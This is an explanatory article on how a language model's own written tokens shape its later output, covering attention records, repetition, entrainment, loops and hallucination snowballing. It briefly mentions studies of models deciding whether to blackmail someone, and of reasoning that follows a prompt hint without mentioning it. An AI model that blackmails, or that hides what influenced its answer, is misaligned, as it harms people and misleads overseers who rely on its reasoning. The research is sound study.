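# How a language model's own statements shape what it writes next, and what this means for tracing its output to sources

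## How a language model reads its own output

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. The model receives the user's question, any attached documents and the developer's instructions as a single text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it processes the prompt and its own reply so far.

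Once a language model has written that a bridge opened in 1931, that claim is part of its input, much like a claim in the user's question, and the model can use it in later text whether or not the date is right. The same applies to the model's remarks about the task ("this looks like a trick question") and about itself. Explaining why a reply came out as it did therefore requires examining both what people supplied and what the model added along the way.

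### One token at a time

At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of many thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text, repeating this until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

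Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the whole process as a product:

p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), with t running from 1 to T.

Here x is the prompt, T is the number of tokens in the reply, and y_t is the token at position t. The left side is the probability of the complete reply given the prompt. Each factor on the right is the probability that the network gives to y_t when its input is the prompt followed by the generated prefix, which is the first t−1 tokens of the reply. At t = 1 the prefix is empty and the factor is p(y_1 | x).

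The equation is the chain rule of probability, which would hold for any way of producing sequences. A language model, however, actually computes the factors from left to right and fixes each token before computing the next factor. Each generated token is therefore both an output and an input, as Nguyen observes. Suppose a biography has reached "was born in" and the network gives 1962 a probability of 0.5 and 1964 a probability of 0.3. If 1964 is drawn, every later factor is conditioned on it, and the text doesn't show that another year was more likely.

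### What a written word leaves behind

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's internal state, a long list of numbers. Self-attention is the only operation within a layer that lets tokens affect each other. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes it in terms of three vectors per token: a query, which encodes what information is relevant at the current position; a key, which encodes the information available at a position; and a value, which holds the content that position would contribute. The layer compares the current token's query with its own key and those of the tokens before it, turns the similarities into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of past tokens stay in memory, so the store grows by one entry with every token.

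Each token the model writes therefore settles one choice among many and leaves a record, the keys and values at its position, which the network computes using all the preceding text. The token "1962" leaves a different record after "was born in" than after "a population of".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested how models use such records when completing rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "fright", for example, the second should end in something like "night". They replaced the internal state at a single position with the state from a run on a different rhyme, then checked which rhyme the model produced. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a swap at the rhyme word redirected the second line, while a swap at the line break after it had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the word to the line break around layer 30, and a swap there produced the other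 rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%, based on five pairs of prompts). A line break has no sound, so its state must have picked up the rhyme from the word before it. The rhyme word was in the prompt, but attention works the same way over the prompt and the model's reply.

The same experiment shows that a model may not use information that is present in its internal state. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there.

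Later tokens draw on what earlier positions computed, but it is less clear whether the network computes these records for that purpose or they just happen to be useful later. Training gives some reason to expect the former. An error at a late position sends corrections back through the attention links, so training adjusts earlier states to serve later predictions, as the 2023 post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a position computes something mainly for later use, from "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to help further on. The evidence favoured breadcrumbs in small GPT-2-style models, but pre-caching became more important at larger scale. Tests on Google's Gemma 2 in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token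 Predictors* (2026) also favoured breadcrumbs, because the features most clearly shaped for later positions contributed less to predicting upcoming tokens than the features that served the immediate prediction. The question is probably still open for the largest models.

Attention is not the only channel in some recent models, which replace it in some layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each new token updates. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super as large examples, and notes that each entry in this state mixes contributions from many tokens, so an entry need not correspond to a particular word. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests two such models by having them process a text and then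 keeping only the attention store or only the recurrent state. With the attention store alone, exact recall stayed at 64–98% of its normal accuracy; with the recurrent state alone, it fell to zero. The language of the answer survived with the recurrent state alone but collapsed without it. In a hybrid model, then, a stated birth year presumably reaches later sentences through attention, while the recurrent state carries more of the manner of writing.

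### Self-mention

A self-mention is a fact that the model states explicitly in its own output and that later tokens can then use. Take a short biography. The model writes that a scientist was born in 1964, and two sentences on, that she became director of her institute in 1994, aged 30. The age follows from the year. If the true year is 1962, the age is wrong too, although the subtraction is flawless and no document anywhere gives the age as 30. (A longer biography would offer more places for the error to spread.)

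Writing down a birth year can matter even when the network has the year stored in its weights, because some models can't compute with a stored fact until they have written it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then asked about people whose biographies, but not the questions about them, had been in the training data. A model that could give everyone's birth month correctly still failed to tell whether a person was born in an even month unless it first wrote the month down. Training on 25,000 worked question-and-answer pairs did not fix this.

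Stronger models have since become less dependent on writing out intermediate steps. A January 2026 post, *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no cot reasoning*, tested questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Smaller models remain far behind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's work, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models read three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then had to give one of these other people's birth years directly. None reliably beat the one-in-three rate of guessing. Asking first who shared the birth year would have split the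 task into two easy questions.

Models also write out intermediate facts when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to show no working, and the models still answered at length about a third of the time. To get a direct answer, the researchers had to write its opening themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, answers that ran long despite the instruction were right 38.0% of the time, against 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% when the model was told to reason step by step. About a third of the long answers contained no extra reasoning, only a restatement of the question or similar padding. For Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer) seemed to add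 only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked for no working, but it added 16.0 points over the forced answers. An experimenter who wants to compare answers with and without a written statement therefore has to prevent the model from writing the statement, not just ask it not to.

### Insertion, removal and resampling

There are three basic ways to find out whether a statement matters to what follows, and they differ in what they hold fixed.

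Insertion puts a statement into the reply and lets the model continue. The prompt, the earlier part of the reply and the inserted statement are fixed, and only the text after them can vary. In the biography, one would write "born in 1970" into the reply and see whether the age changes to match. In a typical recent design, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) alters one step of a chain of thought, discards everything after it and makes the model continue from the altered step. The old continuation has to be discarded because it contains consequences of the old statement, which the model could pick up instead.

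The drawback is that the inserted words are often off-policy, meaning that someone else wrote them and the model might never have written them at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and the like to turn it away from doing so. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other contexts had almost no effect on the outcome. On-policy sentences, which the model itself had sampled at that point and which had the intended meaning, had much larger effects. When a handwritten insertion has no effect, the reason may therefore be that the edit was clumsy.

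To remove a statement, experimenters usually keep the prompt and the text before the statement, then have the model regenerate the text from that point on. But the model may produce the same statement again two sentences later, in which case the statement has only moved. Macar and colleagues therefore intervene repeatedly until the content stops reappearing, and they call the number of interventions needed its resilience.

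Another version keeps the text unchanged but blocks later tokens from attending to one sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in every layer and measured how much the later tokens' probabilities shifted. Because the intervening sentences stay as written, any effect the blocked sentence had on their wording remains. The method aims to measure one sentence's direct influence on another, and it assumes that blocking attention doesn't put the network into an unnatural state.

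Resampling cuts the reply just before the statement and has the model continue from there many times. The prompt and earlier text stay fixed, while the statement varies as the model itself would vary it. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it, then compared the two sets of final answers. The model often rewrites nearly the same sentence, which is uninformative, so they kept only replacements that differed enough in meaning. The comparison measures the sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences. Attention-blocking aims to measure a different quantity, and scores from the two methods agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

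### Direct and indirect effect

The difference between those two quantities has a precise form, and an invented example shows why it matters. A model faces a multiple-choice question. The prompt may contain a hint H, a line reporting that a professor favours option B. In its reasoning the model may write a statement S, "the sample was heated first", which points to B. Answer A is that the model chooses B. Without the hint, S appears with probability 0.2, and with the hint 0.8. The probability of A is then:

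| | S written | S not written |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| No hint | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The probability of A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 with the hint. Without the hint, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The total effect of the hint is the difference, 0.46.

If the written reasoning is held fixed and only the hint is added or removed, the probability of A changes by 0.10, whether or not S is present. This is the direct effect, which bypasses S. The rest of the hint's effect is indirect and comes from making S more likely. If the hint is left out of the prompt but S appears as often as it would have with the hint, 0.8 instead of 0.2, the probability of A rises by 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36.

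A tracer, meaning any method that assigns an answer to its sources, will miss most of the hint's influence if it leaves out S. Suppose it holds the finished reply fixed and measures how much the answer depends on each line of the prompt. It finds 0.10 for the hint, less than a quarter of the true 0.46. Scoring S as well is only part of the fix. It shows that S matters a great deal, but the tracer must also account for why the model wrote S, and in this case the hint made S four times as likely.

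*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines both effects. The direct effect is the average change that H makes at each value of S, weighted by how often that value occurs without the hint: 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.10. The indirect effect is the change from shifting only the frequency of S, with H left out. The two add up to the total here because the hint adds the same 0.10 with or without S, but they don't always. If the hint alone did nothing, so that the 0.3 in the table became 0.2, the total effect would be 0.44, the direct effect 0.02 and the indirect effect still 0.36. The remaining 0.06 comes from the combination, since the hint would then help only when S is present and would also make S more common. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures the indirect effect with the hint left in, which adds the 0.06 to the indirect effect and makes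 the sum exact. Both conventions are valid, but studies that use different ones can report different shares for the same model.

Direct and indirect effects can also work in opposite directions. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which cause thrombosis too.

Effects of this kind are hard to measure in people, because one would have to observe the same person both with and without the treatment. With a language model, one can run the same prompt twice and move text from one run into the other. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, with the entire chain of thought in place of S. They used chains in which an automatic judge found no mention of the hint, though the judge was poor at spotting mentions and may have missed some. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect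 differed from zero for all three of the smaller models they tested and on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger on two of the sets in gemma-3-4b-it, while the indirect effect was larger on two in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A hint that gave the answer away in the prompt's metadata worked mostly directly, and one that marked the right option with black squares worked mostly through the reasoning. In Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, like the pill.

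Macar and colleagues hand-picked one chain for each of 40 questions, choosing chains that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain after every sentence, placed each partial chain in a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The hinted answer became more frequent as they included more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. Because they only chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, the size of the increase can't be generalized to the average chain. But the gradual increase suggests that a real hint seldom works through a single S, as in the table, and instead influences many small choices, including whether to reconsider. Across all the reasoning they collected for these questions, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

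## How a network repeats or avoids words it has already written

A language model asked for three cities in France might write Paris, Lyon and Marseille. Once it has written "Paris", it has to make a second "Paris" less likely while leaving the other cities likely. A model listing facts about a person also has to track which ones it has already given.

### Recall everything, then suppress

A network listing French cities could avoid repeating Paris in at least two ways. The words already on the list could steer recall, so that Paris never comes up again. Or the network could recall every French city it knows at each step and then suppress the ones it has written. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 do the second. They asked both models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an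 actor, and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. That left 70–73% of the countries but only 9–14% of the artists and actors, partly because they matched titles very strictly.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Yan and Jia took the output of each part at the last position before a new answer and passed it through the network's final step, which turns internal states into token scores. The result shows which words' scores that part raises or lowers.

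In the middle layers, attention mainly copies the subject, here France, to the last position. The feed-forward layers then raise the scores of all three answers, whether or not the model has already written them. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the scores of the written answers. The feed-forward layers lower them further, presumably in response to the suppression from attention.

Yan and Jia tested whether the network uses the earlier answers by adding noise to those tokens and then restoring the original internal states in selected places. Restoring the states in the most important places raised the probability of the next correct answer by about 0.55. The increase was similar when they added noise to the country's name instead.

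They also blocked the last position from attending to the earlier answers and compared the feed-forward output with and without the block. Attending to "Paris" lowered the score of Paris, as expected, but raised the scores of the cities not yet written. A written answer therefore makes its own repetition less likely and helps the network recall the others, perhaps because the network can reuse what it computed the first time.

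Each layer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and the heads that often promoted an answer also tended to suppress one often. Blocking a link can understate how much it matters. When Yan and Jia stopped the last position from attending to itself, the feed-forward layers promoted the answers more strongly than before, which made up for some of the loss. All the evidence comes from correct lists, so it doesn't show what fails when a model repeats itself.

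### Any word in the context becomes more likely

Suppression has to work against the tendency of a token to become more likely once it has appeared in the context, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this tendency contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a sentence or a single random word, such as "Promotion", in front of a factual question and measured how the model's scores changed. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the distracting word usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was about Greece, for example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score for "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score for "Asia".

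Entrainment differs from the copying that researchers attribute to induction heads. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the score of B when A comes up again, while entrainment raises B's score even if A does not recur.

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. They used differentiable masking because testing heads one by one would miss those that only matter together, and there are too many combinations to try. The method gives every head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, can't adjust these switches directly because it needs quantities that change smoothly. It instead adjusts a number that sets each switch's odds of being on. The network runs with each switch at 0 or 1, but gradient descent calculates its adjustments using a smooth approximation.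 The network's weights stay fixed. Training lowers the distracting word's score relative to the correct answer's, and a penalty keeps the number of heads identified small.

For questions about capital cities, the method picked out 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. On questions that played no part in the search, switching them off had these effects:

| | Distracting word's score | Its average rank among all tokens | Correct answer's lead in score |
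|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on, no context | 8.75 | 1,756.7 | 10.76 |
| All heads on, distracting context | 12.99 | 37.5 | 7.69 |
| 36 heads off, no context | 7.87 | 1,707.3 | 11.62 |
| 36 heads off, distracting context | 8.01 | 1,289.6 | 13.20 |

With all heads on, the context raised the distracting word's score by 4.24, which multiplies its odds against a token with an unchanged score by about 70. With the 36 heads off, the increase was 0.14. The correct answer ranked first in all four conditions, so the distraction was large but rarely close to changing the answer. In the last row, the correct answer's lead is larger than it was with no distraction. The search rewarded that lead, so the 36 heads may do more than cause entrainment. Still, turning them off lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most three percentage points.

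Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 attention heads for each of the 15 kinds of fact they tested, and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found more overlap. They studied whole sentences in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and collected the heads that appeared in at least half of 16 separate searches. Having a sentence in the context raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. Switching off the shared heads, 2–4% of the total, reduced this increase to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01. Switching off heads chosen for one kind of fact removed nearly all of the effect, but it also lowered accuracy more on questions without any distraction (by 6.8 points,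 against 2.3 for the shared heads).

It is unclear whether larger models resist entrainment better. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared older models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As model size increased, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Liu and Chu, who tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, found that false statements gained slightly more from repetition in larger models. But they scored whole sentences, not just the next token, so the results aren't directly comparable.

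All of these experiments put the distracting text in the prompt. Since attention works the same way on the reply as on the prompt, listing "Paris" in the reply should make the model similarly more likely to write it again, and the late suppression that Yan and Jia found would have to overcome this effect. Neither study measured both effects in the same run. Copying also seems to depend on what the sentence requires. In *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended to an earlier item when the sentence required repeating it, but not in a control case.

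### When promotion wins

In a repetition loop, the model keeps writing the same passage, and any suppression of repeated words fails to stop it. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) had GPT-2, a 2019 model, continue web articles from their first 50 tokens. About 93% of the texts ended in a loop with greedy decoding (one got stuck on "it was a game that was a bit of a hit"), compared with fewer than 1% with sampling.

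Each time a sentence is repeated, a language model becomes more likely to repeat it again. Chiang and Chen took the opening sentences of ordinary articles, placed them after unrelated text one, two or three times, and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation matched the sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.15 after one appearance, 0.33 after two and 0.49 after three. For sentences from GPT-2's own loops, it rose from 0.45 to 0.89, which suggests that some sentences are much more prone to repetition from the start.

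Language models repeat themselves partly because of how they are trained. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) found that a small GPT-2 learns to repeat before it learns much else. Early in training, it predicted a word that had already appeared in the text at about 90% of positions. They then compared three training datasets. When the model was trained on ordinary articles, 60% of its greedy outputs fell into loops. The figure rose to 96% with strings of unrelated sentences that happened to share many common words, and fell to 1.7% with unrelated sentences chosen so that neighbouring ones shared almost no words. The architecture was the same in all three cases, so attention to earlier words doesn't by itself produce loops.

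Entrainment alone would make earlier words more likely without fixing their order, whereas a loop repeats them in the same order. Induction heads could supply that order. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that attributes loops to induction heads dominating the other attention heads. Repetition probably has more than one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that follow natural text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and found that heads contribute differently to the first repeats and to later cycles.

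Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, have made loops a common problem again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. If the smaller model had learned to imitate the larger one perfectly, the rates would match, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

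Researchers have used a small maze to show how a network could come to repeat itself. From a junction, one of n paths leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the right path with probability 1 − p and goes back to the start with probability p. A network that can't tell the paths apart gives each of them a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, that is 0.14 per path against 0.3 for going back, so greedy decoding goes back every time. A small transformer trained on such walks reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. In a chain of thought, the hard step, like choosing the right path, might be the next move in a proof, and the easy step, like going back, might be restating something already established.

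A second maze experiment, whose training examples contained random choices among the paths, suggests that not all repetition comes from the model reading its own choices. On consecutive visits to the junction, the network's top choice stayed the same 80% of the time, and its second choice, which greedy decoding never outputs, stayed the same 60% of the time. The written history can still make a loop harder to leave. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop in the original maze, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

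Current models still loop, though much less than GPT-2 did. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems to provoke loops, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Claude and Gemini models, both from 2025, didn't loop on ordinary competition problems. More recent models can loop too. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a long Chinese task, although a stricter criterion gave a rate of 4–6%. In *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), about 12–14% of Mistral's answers on health misinformation contained loops, in both the 2024 and 2026 data.

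### Stated words and stated facts

The interventions are good evidence that earlier words directly raise and lower the scores of later ones, and that much of the effect passes through attention. The evidence about facts is weaker, because Yan and Jia scored only the first token of each answer, so their results can't distinguish suppressing a city from suppressing a word. For example, San Diego and San Francisco start with the same word, but a model that has listed one should still be able to list the other.

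Liu and Chu come closer to testing the effect of a stated fact. Before asking a model which country Tokyo is in, for example, they gave it either a true statement about another city ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about Tokyo ("Tokyo is part of France"). On questions of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.4% of the time with no statement, 44.7% after a true one and 22.4% after a false one. The false statement lowered accuracy more than the true one in five of the six models. Both statements mention France, so the difference probably comes from what the false one asserts about Tokyo.

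They also put a model's own earlier answer in the prompt and asked the same question again. Accuracy changed by at most four points in five of the models, but in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B it fell from 80.8% to 53.2%. Because the earlier answer was in the prompt, the test doesn't show how a model treats an answer it has already given within the same reply.

Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by internal state and found that, in the loops they studied, the sequence of groups began to cycle before the text repeated word for word. The model was already repeating the same content in different wording, which promoting particular tokens wouldn't produce by itself.

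Promotion and suppression also wouldn't explain how the scientist's birth year leads to an age of 30 later in the biography. That number appears nowhere in the earlier text, so the network has no earlier use of it to repeat or avoid, and experiments on lists, distracting words and loops don't show how the network works it out.

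## Early mistakes that lead to later ones

The wrong age in the invented biography followed logically from the wrong birth year. In other cases, a model supports a wrong answer with a claim that it identifies as false when asked about the claim separately.

### False answers and their justifications

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions whose wrong answers would be easy to check. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The right answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two.

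Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is prime. It replied that 9791 is not prime because it can be factored into 13 × 751, but that product is 9763. In a new session, without the earlier reply, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 answered no both times. They call a claim like this false factorisation a snowballed hallucination, meaning a falsehood that supports an earlier falsehood and that the model can identify as false when asked about it separately.

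The models made the first mistake because they answered before reasoning. People often say yes or no first and explain afterwards, and chat models have learned to do the same. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's replies and 98.4% of GPT-3.5's. But a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and theoretical results suggest that testing a large number for primality, or tracing a route through a large network, takes more consecutive steps than that, so the first word is close to a guess. Once the model has answered that 9791 is not prime, any factors it then gives must be false, because 9791 is prime.

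| | Wrong answers | False claims recognised separately | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 67% | 94% | 67% |

These figures are averages over the three sets, and the results differed greatly between sets. GPT-3.5 identified 97% of its false claims about flights but only 37% of those about factors.

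The prime number set is also the weakest part of the evidence. The wrong answer to its questions is "no", and so is the right answer to every follow-up question about a factor, so a model with a habit of saying no would appear to snowball. That habit can't explain the other two sets, where the wrong answer is "yes". A more direct test would have been to replace "No" with "Yes" at the start of the reply and see whether the false factors disappeared. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, so their evidence that the first word causes the later claim is strong but indirect.

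Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped the two OpenAI models a great deal but did not help Llama. Snowballing could still start inside the reasoning. In one reply, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had two, then used the invented one in its route. The instruction also helped little with questions that combined three problems, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. GPT-3.5 got 60% of these wrong and GPT-4 57%, and the replies showed the same tendency to commit to an answer too early.

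Changing how the models picked tokens made little difference. At higher temperatures, GPT-4's error rate stayed at 82–83%. Beam search, which develops several candidate replies in parallel and can drop one that began badly, did not change Llama's average error rate, though Llama made fewer errors on primes and more on senators. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the main test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 76% of the questions wrong and GPT-3.5 got 89% wrong.

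### Training on correct text, running on one's own

During most of its training, a language model predicts each token of a text that already exists, a method called teacher forcing. If the text has "1962" and the model favoured "1964", training adjusts the model and continues from "1962". When the model writes its own text, it has to continue from "1964". Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias, and Zhang and colleagues consider it the likely cause of snowballing. They also point out that published text rarely includes its revision history. An author who notices a wrong date deletes it, so a model sees few examples of a statement followed by its retraction.

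Exposure bias alone could explain why a model becomes unreliable after a mistake, since the input is unfamiliar, but it doesn't obviously explain why the next claims would support the mistake. That probably happens because the model also learns in training that texts tend to be consistent. If it has mistakenly written "9791 is not prime", for example, a pair of factors is a very ordinary continuation.

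Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, instead has the model write whole replies and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore practises continuing from its own mistakes, and it can be rewarded for repairing them.

### Models that reason before answering

No one seems to have published a rerun of the three question sets on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. These models no longer have to guess the answer in their first word, but a mistake in the chain of thought stays in the context just as the word "No" did.

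*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) comes closest to a repeat. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, kept returning to wrong answers, often with fabricated details, and did so more often when it reasoned for longer. In one example, the reasoning started uncertain and grew steadily more confident. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), later steps of faulty reasoning tended to attend to earlier faulty steps. Both observations fit snowballing, but a model might also return to a wrong answer because it was likely to give that answer from the start.

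An experiment that changes what the model reads avoids this ambiguity. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. They used problems that their reference models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each, five of the models scored as follows:

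| | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B lost well over half. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. Even when GPT-OSS-20B itself correctly concluded that the draft was wrong, its accuracy stayed low, while two Nemotron models from Nvidia recovered in the same situation.

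Cheng and colleagues also looked at what the models took from the drafts, using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. They chose this game because every solution can be drawn as a tree and the differences between two trees can be counted. Solutions written with the wrong draft in context were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it, so a model can reject an answer and still be influenced by how that answer was reached.

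The wrong drafts were in the prompt and often came from another model, so most of these results show how wrong text affects a model, whoever wrote it. In one test, though, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous attempt. Its accuracy gradually fell, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts raised it.

### A running total

In snowballing, one false claim supports another. A model's earlier mistakes can also make unrelated new mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this with a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first words are "alarm" (88)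 and "coach" (−31), the reply should be 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the second reply should be −39.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. By turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. If the model had written 67 instead of 57, for example, a second reply of −29 would count as correct. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects new mistakes, not old ones carried forward.

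The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share with wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier reply was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of wrong replies, which they call the self-conditioning effect.

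Larger models handled length much better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also dropped as the history filled with errors. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples in the context, including patterns of errors. When most totals in the history are wrong, another wrong total is arguably the most likely continuation.

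A model can also repeat a specific wrong answer from earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. Contextual entrainment would produce this repetition, but it can't easily explain the errors in the running totals, where the correct sum and the likely mistakes change every turn.

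Written reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, and the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not help, but that test is harder to interpret because it required artificial reasoning in the history.

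This looks inconsistent with the contextual drag results, in which Qwen3-32B reasoned at length and still lost 13 points. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine the incorrect draft. Reasoning seems to protect a model less when the model has to work through its earlier mistakes than when it can ignore them.

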